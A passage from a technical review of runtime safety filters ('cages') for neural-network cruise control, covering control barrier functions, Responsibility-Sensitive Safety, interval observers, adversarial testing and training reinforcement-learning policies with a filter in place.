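The shallow network crashed by pressing the accelerator, which is the correct command on an open road. A lower static limit on the throttle would not solve the problem. Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 m/s with a headway of two seconds, or 50 metres, and a static limit allows the car behind only enough throttle to hold that speed, so it could never accelerate from 25 m/s. The lead car brakes at 5 m/s² to 17 m/s, which takes 1.6 seconds and shortens the gap to 43.6 metres. If the car behind holds its speed, the gap then shrinks by 8 metres a second, and the cars collide about seven seconds after the lead car first braked.

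To prevent the crash, the limit has to force the car to brake. A static limit that forces braking applies all the time, so the car would stop and stay stopped. A rate limit would only delay the collision, because the network kept accelerating until impact. NASA's floating limiter would not prevent it either, because a moderate throttle command that builds up gradually stays inside its band.

The dynamic bound does better with very little information. In the same example, the headway falls to 1.6 seconds when the gap is 40 metres, about two seconds after the lead car starts braking. The rule then requires braking of at least 0.2. If that slows the car at 2 m/s², it matches the speed of the car ahead in four seconds, and the gap shrinks by 16 metres to 24 metres. Light braking is enough because using the distance lets the cage act early.

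Kuutti and colleagues did not compare their cage with a static one. The argument above makes that experiment almost unnecessary for deciding whether a constant could replace the measured distance. A comparison with simpler dynamic cages, such as the headway rule alone or an ordinary automatic emergency brake, would have been more informative because it would have shown how much of the cage's complexity the result required.

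### How much ten hours can prove

The cage clearly helped prevent crashes. With about one emergency an hour, each configuration was tested in roughly ten, and the uncaged shallow network crashed six times. If the cage had made no difference, so that each emergency still carried a 60% chance of a crash, the chance of getting through ten without one would be about 1 in 10,000.

The risk that remains with the cage is much less certain. If the caged network crashed in 26% of emergencies, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through ten in a row without a crash, so a crash rate of, say, 20% can't be ruled out. There is even less evidence for slippery roads. If the simulator chose the friction coefficient evenly between 0.4 and 1.0, only about three of the ten emergencies had a coefficient below 0.6.

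Later work by the same group shows that ten uneventful hours can be misleading. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) put the deep network from the cage study behind a lead car controlled by a second network. They rewarded the second network for reducing the headway, so it learned by trial and error how to cause collisions. They limited the lead car's braking to 6 m/s², as in the original emergencies, and kept its speed within set ranges.

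The deep network, which had driven for ten hours without a crash or an intervention, now crashed 11,227 times in 50,000 five-minute episodes. Even when the hostile car stayed within the speeds of the original training data, the network crashed in 19% of episodes. The researchers traced this to the network accelerating to close the gap when the headway was more than two seconds, even if the car ahead was braking and the two speeds were already far apart. The hostile car learned to speed up, wait until the follower was accelerating hard to catch up, and then brake as hard as it could.

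Training can remove much of this weakness. Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2021), in *ARC*, trained the network further against 25 hostile lead cars at once. In 2,500 episodes with new hostile cars, the original network crashed about 800 times and the improved one 78 times, a reduction of 90%. The improved network still crashed in 3% of these episodes, so a cage would still be useful.

It is not known whether this particular cage could do that, because the group did not report testing it against the hostile cars. It may not, because the flaw appears at headways above two seconds, where the headway rule does nothing, and the time-to-collision rule does nothing until 2.5 seconds before impact. The cage would therefore let the network build up a high closing speed and would then have to shed that speed in the remaining distance.

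### Friction and the choice of thresholds

The researchers took their initial thresholds from earlier traffic safety studies and adjusted them by hand to avoid collisions while limiting unnecessary interventions. They do not describe a separate set of scenarios for this tuning. If they tuned the thresholds on drives like those in the test, the result somewhat overstates how well the cage works.

Fixed thresholds also don't match human judgement very closely. In *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026), nine people sat in a moving simulator behind a car that braked, and pressed the brake whenever they felt unsafe. Common thresholds from the literature, including a headway of 1 second and a time to collision of 1.5 seconds, did not consistently predict when they braked. The paper attributes this to people also reacting to how long a borderline situation has lasted.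 The Surrey cage has no memory, so it treats ten seconds at a headway of 1.7 seconds the same as an instant. The finding is only suggestive, because the study had nine participants and fitted a separate model to each, and a cage that braked like a person would not necessarily brake safely.

Omitting friction is more serious, because the thresholds stay the same when a slippery road lengthens the stopping distance. In the earlier example of a car travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary lorry, the time-to-collision rule first applies at 62.5 metres. With a friction coefficient of 1.0, full braking stops the car in about 32 metres. At 0.4 it takes about 80 metres, so the cage acts too late to prevent the collision. The tests covered the same range of friction without a crash, but the car in front was always moving at 17 m/s or more, so the following car had to lose much less speed to avoid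 hitting it.

Production emergency brakes have the same weakness. In a study from the supplier Bosch, *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations*, Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues (2025) simulated real German crashes with automatic braking added. They list low, unknown friction as one reason a crash can still happen, because the system then miscalculates the last moment at which braking would help. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) describes a remedy that fits the cage's design, a time-to-collision threshold that is usually two seconds and rises as friction falls.

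That remedy needs an estimate of friction, which can come too late. In a highway simulation in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), the car updates its estimate only after it reaches the slippery stretch. By then, braking alone may not prevent a collision with an obstacle on that stretch or just beyond it. A designer could avoid the need for an estimate by always assuming the lowest plausible friction, but the cage would then brake early on dry roads.

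### Perfect sensors and a single lane

The simulator gave the cage the exact distance and speed of the car ahead, but a cage in a real car would take them from a radar or camera. In the worked example, a sensor that reports 25 metres when the true distance is 20 raises the calculated headway from 0.8 to 1.0 seconds and lowers the required braking from 0.7 to 0.5. A sensor that misses the car removes the limit. Kuutti and colleagues list the effect of faulty measurements as future work.

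The design makes such faults more harmful than necessary because the network also uses headway and relative speed as inputs. If the radar overestimates the gap, the network accelerates and the cage permits it. Shared faults like this undermine the argument for giving the cage a high ASIL and the network a low one. A second distance sensor reserved for the cage would help, but it would be another component to develop and maintain.

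The simulation had only two cars on a one-lane road, so no other car could cut in. If a car travelling at 27 m/s moved in 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 m/s, the gap would grow and there would be no immediate danger, but the headway would be 0.8 seconds and the cage would require braking of 0.7. There was also no traffic behind the following car, so sudden braking of that strength could not cause a rear-end collision. The experiment could therefore show the benefits of extra braking but few of its drawbacks.

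The emergency braking system that Zimmermann and colleagues simulated applies full braking only if it predicts a collision, the time to collision is below 1.25 seconds, and the driver can no longer steer clear. They note that wrongly triggered full braking is dangerous, so the sensor data behind it must meet an ASIL. They say braking of up to 4 m/s² needs no such classification. The Surrey cage can impose full braking based on headway alone, so its distance measurement would have to meet an ASIL. Capping the cage's braking at 4 m/s² would make it easier to certify, but would also remove the hard braking it needs when the car ahead makes an emergency stop at 6 m/s².

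## Limits computed from a model of the vehicle's motion

Kuutti and colleagues tuned their braking thresholds by hand, but designers can also derive a limit from the equations that describe how the gap between two cars changes. Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada (2014) did this in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* for a car that holds a set speed until it catches up with slower traffic. They started from the rule of thumb that drivers should keep a gap in metres of at least half their speed in kilometres per hour, which is equivalent to a time headway of 1.8 seconds.

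### From a headway rule to an acceleration limit

The derivation starts with a quantity h, which measures how much room the car has to spare:

h = D − τv

Here D is the gap, v is the car's own speed and τ is the required headway. The value of h is positive when the car is further back than the rule requires and negative when it is too close.

The next step is to work out how fast h changes. The gap grows at the rate v_lead − v, where v_lead is the speed of the car ahead, and the car's own speed changes at the rate a, its acceleration. Therefore

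dh/dt = v_lead − v − τa

A rule that never let h fall would be safe, but it would stop a car from catching up with slower traffic a kilometre away. Ames and colleagues instead let h fall quickly while it is large and more and more slowly as it approaches zero. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, include a simple version of this condition:

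dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. If γ is 0.5 per second, a car with 46 metres to spare may use up at most 23 metres of it per second, and a car with 6 metres to spare at most 3. Substituting the expression for dh/dt and solving for a gives the limit:

a ≤ (v_lead − v + γh)/τ

This dynamic bound has only an upper limit. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) presents such a filter as an optimisation problem. When there is only one command and one condition, the solution is to clamp the command. Control theorists call h a control barrier function if some available command satisfies the condition in every state where the designer relies on h.

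Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s behind another at 25 m/s, with τ = 1.8 seconds and γ = 0.5 per second. The headway rule requires a gap of 54 metres. The last column shows the result if the cage also applies openpilot's static limits of +2 and −3.5 m/s².

| Gap | Room to spare, h | Highest permitted acceleration | Result with the static limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 46 m | 10 m/s² | The static cap of 2 m/s² decides |
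| 60 m | 6 m | −1.1 m/s² | The car must brake at 1.1 m/s² or more |
| 40 m | −14 m | −6.7 m/s² | No command satisfies both limits |

At 60 metres the headway is 2 seconds, which is longer than required, but the car has to brake because the gap is shrinking by 5 metres per second. The Surrey cage would not intervene yet, because its headway rule begins at 1.6 seconds and the time to collision is still 12 seconds.

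### What the condition guarantees

If h starts at or above zero and the condition always holds, h stays at or above its starting value times e^(−γt), which is never negative. The headway therefore stays at 1.8 seconds or more, whatever the network's output. This remains true when the car ahead brakes, because the limit falls as v_lead falls. But the argument assumes that the car can always brake as hard as the formula requires.

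If the car is already too close, the same condition makes it drop back. At a gap of 40 metres, h is −14 metres and has to rise at 7 metres per second or more. The remaining shortfall then halves every 1.4 seconds.

Errors in the model weaken the guarantee by an amount that designers can calculate. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) examines a model that omits the road's slope. On a downhill slope, gravity adds roughly g times the gradient to the car's acceleration, where g is 9.8 m/s². The gap can then fall short of the required distance by up to 1.8 × g × gradient/γ. With γ = 0.5 and a gradient of 3%, this is about 1.1 metres.

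The designer still has to choose γ. At the 60-metre gap, a γ of 0.1 would require braking at 2.4 m/s², whereas a γ of 2 would still allow the car to accelerate at 3.9 m/s². In theory, all three values keep the headway above 1.8 seconds. A larger γ restricts the network less, but leaves more of the braking until the end.

### When the limit requires more braking than the cap allows

At the 40-metre gap, the dynamic bound requires braking of at least 6.7 m/s², but the static cap allows no more than 3.5. The clamping formula would return −6.7 and violate the static cap. A cage that blocks excessive commands, as openpilot's panda does, might be worse, because if the software passed on the required 6.7 without clamping it first, the panda would send no braking command at all.

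Suppose the designer gives the static cap priority and the car brakes at 3.5 m/s². If the car ahead keeps its speed, the braking the formula requires falls to 3.5 m/s² after about 1.1 seconds, and the gap never drops below 36 metres. In this example, the conflict delays the return to a safe headway but does not cause a crash.

If the car had started at a safe distance behind a car moving at constant speed and had obeyed the bound, the gap would not have shrunk to 40 metres. When h is zero, the required braking is (v − v_lead)/τ, or 2.8 m/s² in this example, which is within the cap. The gap could be 40 metres because another car cut in or because the radar detected the car ahead late.

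At higher closing speeds, the conflict can arise even from a safe starting position. When h is zero, a closing speed above 6.3 m/s requires more than 3.5 m/s² of braking. For example, a car approaching a stationary lorry at 25 m/s needs 89 metres to stop at 3.5 m/s², but at 100 metres the formula still allows it to accelerate at 1.4 m/s². If the car holds its speed until the limit forces it to brake at 95 metres, the required braking peaks at 4.8 m/s².

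*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) attributes this failure to conditions that constrain only the next step. Such a condition lets the margin shrink by a fixed fraction per step at any speed, but stopping distance grows with the square of speed. By the time the condition requires braking, the car may be unable to stop within the remaining margin.

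A smaller γ makes the car brake earlier and more gently. In the lorry example, halving γ to 0.25 makes the limit take effect at 145 metres instead of 95, and the required braking peaks at about 3.3 m/s². For cruise control, *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) chooses the corresponding constant small enough to respect the braking limit. *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (2023) finds that whether the problem has a solution depends heavily on such constants, and adjusts them during driving as the command nears its limit.

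The 2014 paper builds the braking limit into h itself:

h_F = D − τv − (v − v_lead)²/(2b)

where b is the strongest braking available. The last term is how much the gap shrinks while the car brakes at b down to the speed of the car ahead. When h_F is zero and the car ahead keeps its speed, the required braking is

w/(τ + w/b)

where w is the closing speed. This is less than b for any closing speed, so a permitted command always exists.

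With b = 3.5 m/s², the extra term adds 3.6 metres to the required gap when the speeds are 30 and 25 m/s. For the car approaching the stationary lorry at 25 m/s, it adds 89 metres and brings the total to 134 metres, so the radar has to detect the lorry from more than 134 metres away.

Ames and colleagues simulated a car that started at 20 m/s, 100 metres behind another travelling at 13.9 m/s. They wanted to keep acceleration and braking within 0.3 g, about 2.9 m/s². With only the simple headway condition, the car accelerated and braked harder than that. With the force limits and the extra term, it stayed within 0.3 g, but it braked earlier and kept a larger gap.

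That version assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. *Supplemental material for "Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs"* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) derives formulas for a car ahead that may brake as hard as it can. Suppose the following car is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at 3.5 m/s², while the car ahead is travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². The simpler of these formulas then requires a gap of 130 metres, compared with 58 metres if the car ahead keeps its speed. Most of the increase comes from the difference in braking ability. The static braking cap, which protects against unwarranted hard stops, therefore forces the following car to keep much further back.

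### Allowing for sensor error

If the radar reports 60 metres but may be wrong by 5, the true gap could be 55 metres. At that distance h is only 1 metre, and the required braking rises from 1.1 to 2.5 m/s².

The limit rises with the gap and the speed of the car ahead, and falls as the car's own speed increases. The cage can therefore cover every combination of errors by using the lowest plausible gap, the lowest plausible speed for the car ahead, and the highest plausible value of the car's own speed. Suppose the car ahead may be travelling at 24 m/s instead of 25, and the car itself at 30.5 m/s instead of 30. Together with the shorter gap, these errors raise the required braking to 3.6 m/s², just above the static cap. Fairly small measurement errors can cause a conflict that would not exist with perfect sensors.

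Interval observers can supply these ranges. An ordinary observer is a program that runs a model of the machine alongside the machine itself and corrects the model's estimate with each new measurement. An interval observer runs two such estimates, one at or below the true value and one at or above it. The designer chooses how strongly each estimate responds to measurements so that a true state that starts between the two estimates always stays between them.

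Xiang (2021), in *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems*, extends this method to machines that contain neural networks. The observer also needs a range for the network's output, which Xiang calculates from the original weights. To get the lower bound, Xiang multiplies each positive weight by the lowest possible input and each negative weight by the highest. Swapping the two inputs gives the upper bound.

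Suppose one unit in the network computes 0.1 × gap − 0.2 × closing speed. If the gap is between 55 and 65 metres and the closing speed is between 4 and 6 m/s, the lowest result is 5.5 − 1.2 = 4.3 and the highest is 6.5 − 0.8 = 5.7. The calculation repeats this step layer by layer. It works because the usual activation functions, which transform each unit's result, never decrease when their input increases.

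This is quick enough to do while the machine operates. By contrast, Xiang notes that proving some properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network in advance took more than 100 hours. If the network receives only sensor measurements, the choice of correction strengths does not depend on the network, so the method can handle networks of any size.

A range that contains the true value can still be too wide to be useful. If the lower bound on the gap keeps falling, the cage will eventually stop the car on an open road. Xiang therefore also designs the observer so that the difference between the two estimates stays bounded, and tests it on a cruise-control system. *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies a related design to a simulation of vehicle steering.

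The guarantee depends on a correct model, a correct starting range and known bounds on outside inputs, such as the acceleration of the car ahead. If the designer assumes that this car never brakes harder than 6 m/s² and it brakes at 8 m/s², the true gap can fall outside the observer's range. If the radar misses the car altogether, the observer has no starting range.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

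Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) makes the assumption about the car ahead explicit. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it as a mathematical version of the legal duty to take reasonable care. They argue that no car can rule out every accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot stop other cars from hitting it. RSS instead defines what a careful driver may assume about other road users.

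For two cars in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)²/(2 b_rear) − v_f²/(2 b_front)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst permitted behaviour by both cars. The front car suddenly brakes at b_front, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect. The rear car accelerates at a_acc until its response time is over and then brakes at b_rear, the least it must manage. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

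If the gap falls below d_min, the rear car must respond within ρ seconds and then brake at b_rear or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front if the assumptions hold and neither car reverses. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars travelling in the same direction.

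The choice of b_front largely determines how much road each car occupies. The table below applies the formula to a lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a_acc = 2 m/s² and b_rear = 5 m/s².

| Assumed braking of the car ahead | Minimum gap | Time headway | Most cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 28 m | 1.1 s | 2,700 |
| 8 m/s² | 41 m | 1.7 s | 1,940 |
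| 10 m/s² | 49 m | 2.0 s | 1,660 |
| Unlimited (stops instantly) | 80 m | 3.2 s | 1,050 |

A lane can carry more than two and a half times as many cars if following distances are based on the car ahead braking at 6 m/s² at most, rather than stopping instantly. But if the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the 28-metre gap is 13 metres too short, and the rear car can hit it even when following the rule exactly. The rear car can't measure how hard the car ahead can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue that regulators should set these values, because they determine what drivers and machines may assume about one another.

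The rear car's braking affects the minimum gap just as much. If a static cap limits its braking to 3.5 m/s² and the designer assumes 8 m/s² for the car ahead, the gap grows from 41 to 70 metres, and the lane carries at most about 1,200 cars an hour. *Vision Zero* (2019) generalises the formula so that designers can assume other braking patterns for either car. The aim is to prevent accidents without reducing traffic flow.

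*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method, separates static parameters, such as the assumed braking rates, from the speeds and positions that change during driving, and notes that the required responses can be harsh. A cage based on RSS would allow acceleration up to a_acc while the gap is safe. If the gap became unsafe, the cage would require braking at b_rear once the response time had passed. The barrier condition changes the limit gradually, but it requires a value for γ.

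RSS also avoids some of the conflicts between limits calculated for different cars. The cage can calculate an acceleration limit for each car separately and apply the lowest, because RSS has no rule that makes a car speed up when another approaches from behind. Such a rule could conflict with braking for the car ahead.

### Tests on learned cruise control

In *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used a large simulation to measure how much a state-dependent filter helps networks that receive no further training. They tested 11 learned cruise controllers and one rule-based controller. Three of the learned controllers were trained to imitate recorded driving, and the other eight were trained on recorded data by reinforcement learning. The tests varied the car's mass, the slope of the road and the strength of the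 actuators. The car ahead braked at 4 m/s² in every run.

Each of the 2,400 runs lasted up to 50 seconds. The required gap was 3 metres plus 1.5 seconds of headway, and the filters received exact measurements from the simulator. The barrier filters let the room to spare shrink by at most 20% in each 0.1-second step, which is roughly a γ of 2 per second. One barrier filter used a single model of the car, and the other chose a command that satisfied the condition for eight combinations of mass, slope and actuator strength.

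Three other filters also used the eight models, but they required a small margin to remain after the next step instead of limiting how fast the room shrank. For the first filter, Zhou and colleagues used 500 recorded steps to set a margin larger than about 90% of the model's prediction errors. The second started with this margin and raised it whenever recent errors were larger. It also dropped car models that predicted recent steps poorly. The third used a fixed margin about five times as large as the first filter's.

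| Filter | Runs with a safe gap throughout | Crashes | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 904 | None |
| Barrier, one car model | 1,785 | 0 | 8.1% |
| Barrier, eight car models | 2,375 | 0 | 8.0% |
| Small fixed margin | 2,133 | 0 | 6.5% |
| Margin updated while driving | 2,262 | 0 | 6.6% |
| Large fixed margin | 2,287 | 0 | 6.8% |

Zhou and colleagues did not test a separate static cap on the commands, but the unfiltered runs come close to such a test because the simulator limited the force on the car to between −6,000 and 4,000 newtons. For a 1,500-kilogram car, that is about −4 to +2.7 m/s², only slightly wider than openpilot's limits. Without an attentive driver, the cars crashed in 38% of runs. A tighter cap on acceleration might have prevented some of these crashes, but it could not have made a car brake.

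The eight-model barrier filter kept the gap safe in 99% of runs, compared with 74% for the one-model version, and intervened about as often. Its additional context was a list of ways the car might differ from the designer's model, which required more calculation but no extra sensor.

The benefit of updating the margin during driving was less clear. The updated margin did better than the small fixed margin but slightly worse than the large one. In a separate test of 180 runs, a fixed margin selected on other data kept the gap safe in 162 runs and the updated margin in 158, a difference that could be due to chance. A designer who can choose a good fixed margin in advance may therefore gain nothing from a more complicated one.

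As with RSS, the most important assumption was about the other driver. The model assumed that the car ahead would keep its speed, which caused most of the large prediction errors. Of the errors above the margin, 97% occurred while that car was accelerating or braking. When it brakes at 4 m/s², its speed changes by 0.4 m/s in one step, which is about the size of the largest errors. In a later check on 120 runs, adding three possible accelerations of the car ahead to the model removed nearly all of this error.

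The conflict between the required and available braking also appeared in these tests. When the filter found no command that satisfied all its conditions, or when its solution failed a final check, it applied full braking. The eight-model barrier filter did so in 0.7% of steps.

Filtering made the ride rougher. In a smaller test of 180 runs, the barrier filter with eight models raised a measure of strong jerk from 0.76 to 2.03 m/s³. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because many of the unfiltered cars crashed instead of braking. Zhou and colleagues also tried versions of the large-margin filter that penalised sudden changes in the command. The lightest penalty cut jerk by 8% and reduced the share of safe runs by about one percentage point. Stronger penalties cut jerk by 31% to 70%, but about 7% of runs went from safe to unsafe.

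Adding the small margin to an otherwise identical filter raised the average error in speed by only 0.002 m/s and the error in the gap by only 5 centimetres. On a powerful desktop graphics card, 95% of the calculations for the margin filters took less than 3 to 6 milliseconds, depending on the filter, out of the 100 available in each step. The eight-model barrier filter was about as fast as the slower of these. A car's safety processor would be slower, and Zhou and colleagues leave tests on such hardware to future work.

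### Looking ahead until every car has stopped

Cruise control involves one lane and one car ahead, but Xu and colleagues tested a filter on learned policies that steer and control the speed of many cars at a roundabout and a junction. To leave the cars enough room to brake, the filter predicts what would happen if every car applied the network's command for one step and then braked fully along its route until it stopped. The filter uses the smallest clearance at any point in this prediction as h and limits how fast h may fall.

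If the cars start from a state in which they can all stop safely, the filter always has a permitted command, because full braking along the route satisfies every condition. A mild correction is usually enough, so the filter brakes fully less often than methods that switch straight to the emergency manoeuvre. Each car calculates its own command after receiving the others' positions, speeds and routes, and the calculations were fast enough for real-time use in dense traffic.

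The filter prevented every collision in simulation. Collisions, lost guarantees and full braking were far more common with the other filters that Xu and colleagues tested. The researchers also tested their filter on traffic recorded at a roundabout, where 1,264 human-driven vehicles had covered 115 kilometres. The filtered policies had a median travel time 14% shorter than the human drivers' and no collisions.

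That comparison does not show how much time the filter itself adds, because the human drivers did not have the same information. The guarantee requires all the cars to cooperate and to exchange their data without delay or loss. A cyclist, or a single car that doesn't broadcast its route, would break this assumption. The filter gives the networks more freedom by relying on equipment in every other vehicle.

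### When a correct limit disrupts a good policy

A filter can also make a learned controller worse. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tests how well a trained network keeps small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. As the filter on the network's commands became more aggressive, near mid-air collisions rose almost to the baseline rate. The network resolved conflicts through sequences of manoeuvres, which the filter interrupted because it checked each command against a single-step condition. The drones also had only a fixed set of actions, so the filter could not make small corrections.

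The second filter, which changed the network's inputs instead of its commands, worked better. It estimated the worst positions consistent with the unreliable navigation data, using the same kind of worst-case range as an interval observer. The network received these positions and chose its own response. However, this filter lacked the command filter's guarantee, because safety again depended on the network responding correctly. The network had learned its manoeuvres without the filter, so it had never encountered a cage changing its commands during training.

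## Training a network inside a cage

Developers can prepare a network for its cage by running the cage during training, and they can also use its corrections as training data.

How much a network can learn from a correction depends on the type of limit. Suppose a static limit caps the pedal command at 0.3 and the network outputs 0.8. The cage replaces 0.8 with 0.3 both on an empty road and ten metres behind a lorry, so the network can learn only that its command was out of range. A dynamic bound gives a correction that depends on the situation. Under the Surrey group's braking rules, for example, a car with a headway of 0.8 seconds has to brake at 0.7 or harder. If the network outputs light throttle, the correction pairs that situation with a safer command, which is the kind of example imitation learning needs.

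### Interventions as training labels

In 2019 Kuutti and colleagues used these pairs to retrain their shallow network, which had crashed six times in ten hours without a cage. They added the interventions to the original training set, with the cage's command as the label (the output the network should learn to produce), and trained the network for another 100,000 steps. In ten more hours of driving, interventions fell from 360 to 198. The lowest headway rose from 0.78 to 1.15 seconds and the smallest gap from 7.3 to 13.1 metres.

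The researchers did not compare this with a network that trained for another 100,000 steps on the old data alone, so some of the improvement may have come from the longer training. The original data contained 375,000 examples, so if the 360 interventions were the only new labels, they made up about 0.1% of the enlarged set.

Another weakness of the labels is that the cage commands the least braking its rules allow, which is not necessarily the best command. A network that reproduces this command with small random errors will brake slightly too little about half the time and trigger the cage again. This may be one reason 198 interventions remained.

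The method resembles DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which addresses a common problem in imitation learning. A network that imitates an expert learns only from situations the expert got into, but its own small errors take the car into other situations, for which it has no examples. With DAgger, developers let the network drive, ask the expert what the right command would have been in each situation the network reached, add the answers to the training set and retrain.

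Kuutti and colleagues argue that labelling for DAgger would be laborious with a human driver as the expert. Ten hours of driving in steps of 0.04 seconds contain 900,000 situations to label, whereas the cage produced its 360 labels automatically. But the cage provides no label until the network breaks a limit, while DAgger can correct a mediocre command long before it leads to danger. Errors in the cage also end up in the labels. If the cage's thresholds ignore friction, the network learns to brake too late on slippery roads.

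The expert in this experiment was the simulator's own driver program, which could have labelled every situation with little effort. That would have made a direct comparison with DAgger easy, but the group did not report one.

### Reinforcement learning with the cage switched on

In 2021 Kuutti and colleagues made the cage part of the training. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out commands and a training program adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. Their method trains two networks together, an actor that chooses the pedal command and a critic that estimates how much future reward each command will bring. Training shifts the actor's output towards commands with higher estimates.

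The reward was highest at a headway of two seconds. Training lasted 5,000 episodes of up to five minutes each, and the cage applied the same braking rules as in 2019. The reward was reduced by 0.1 for every time step in which the network broke those rules. The best networks earned about 7,500 per episode of 7,500 steps, or about 1 per step, so the penalty was about a tenth of the reward for a good step.

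The deep network crashed 30 times during training without the cage and never crashed with it. The version with both the cage and the penalty reached the highest reward first, ahead of a version with the cage alone, although all versions eventually reached the same level.

The group then removed the cage and tested each network in 120 runs of up to five minutes.

| Network | Cage in training | Runs with a collision | Lowest headway | Smallest gap |
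|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | No | 0 | 1.53 s | 15.3 m |
| Deep | Yes | 0 | 1.69 s | 13.4 m |
| Shallow | No | 120 | 0 s | 0 m |
| Shallow | Yes | 0 | 0.79 s | 5.8 m |

The cage made the largest difference for the shallow network. Without it, the network never learned to drive and crashed in every run. The version trained with the cage had no crashes, but at its lowest headway of 0.79 seconds the cage would have required braking of 0.71.

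Both deep networks drove safely. The one trained with the cage always kept a headway above 1.6 seconds, the point at which the braking rule begins, while the other sometimes fell below it. The network trained with the cage had the shorter minimum gap, 13.4 metres against 15.3, but this is not very worrying because the lead car must have been pulling away at the time. With a headway of at least 1.69 seconds, the following car could have been travelling at no more than 7.9 m/s at that distance, and the lead car never drove slower than 17 m/s. The difference in headway is not strong evidence that training with the cage helps, because the researchers report only one network of each kind, and training them again might have reversed the order.

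They also trained hostile lead cars against each network, as they had done in 2020. Three hostile cars trained for 2,500 episodes each at the original speeds, and three more at 12 to 30 m/s. Neither deep network crashed, although hostile cars had caused thousands of crashes with the 2019 deep network, which had learned by imitation. The headway of the deep network trained with the cage was slightly longer on average and varied much less. The shallow network trained without the cage kept crashing. The one trained with the cage avoided collisions, but the hostile cars got much closer to it in the lower speed range.

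The driving tests do not include the network trained with the cage but without the penalty, so they do not show whether the corrections or the penalty made the shallow network safe. This matters once the cage is removed.

### Why a network can come to depend on its cage

During training with a cage, a dangerous command no longer leads to a crash. Suppose the headway is 0.8 seconds and the cage requires braking of 0.7. The cage then replaces full throttle, no pedal and light braking of 0.3 with braking of 0.7. All three commands lead to the same next situation and the same reward, so an accurate critic gives them the same estimate, and the actor gets no training signal to move from full throttle towards the brake. The network can keep producing full throttle at that headway without any effect on its reward. If someone then removes the cage, the car accelerates into the vehicle ahead.

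Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They prove that it removes the part of the training signal that would push a forbidden command back towards the limit. An inaccurate critic can weaken the effect, because its estimates for the three commands will differ slightly, but designers can hardly rely on that.

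In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured how often networks become dependent on the cage. They trained 880 networks, ten for each of 88 set-ups, each with a different random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. In the docking tasks, the cage enforced a dynamic bound, a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached its target. The team compared training without a cage, with a cage, and with a cage plus a penalty for each intervention. They then tested the finished networks with and without the cage.

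In these experiments, networks sometimes became dependent on the cage. Chance played a part, because networks from the same set-up differed. In one two-dimensional docking set-up, removing the cage cut the success rate from 92% to 34% without a penalty, and from 73% to 46% with one. In the three-dimensional version with a penalty, the networks did about equally well with the cage (89%) and without it (92%). On the pendulum, networks trained with the same type of cage, with or without a penalty, balanced it every time, both with the cage and without it.

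A network can depend on its cage even if it succeeds almost as often without it. In a two-dimensional docking task, networks trained with another type of cage and no penalty docked 85% of the time with the cage and 83% without it. But without the cage, they broke the speed limits in 155 of 230 time steps on average. Networks trained the same way but with a penalty broke them in about one step out of 700.

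For networks that would later operate without a cage, Hamilton and colleagues found that the most consistent method was to train without one and penalise violations directly. They recommended a cage with a penalty when training itself has to be safe, and concluded that a well-designed reward generally mattered more than safe exploration. However, their tasks were fairly simple, and they left studying the effect of the penalty's size to later work.

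### How large the penalty has to be

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied the penalty for a simulated quadrotor drone flying a figure of eight. Their filter predicted the drone's motion and made the smallest correction that kept it within limits on position, speed and tilt. The penalty was a weight multiplied by the square of the correction. The table gives the average return (the total reward for a flight before penalties) out of a possible 250.

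| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a penalty weight of 1, the networks achieved the best return with the filter but could barely follow the path without it. A weight of 10 removed this dependence on average and reduced the return with the filter by less than 2%, although results without the filter still varied widely. At 100, the penalty began to reduce the return noticeably.

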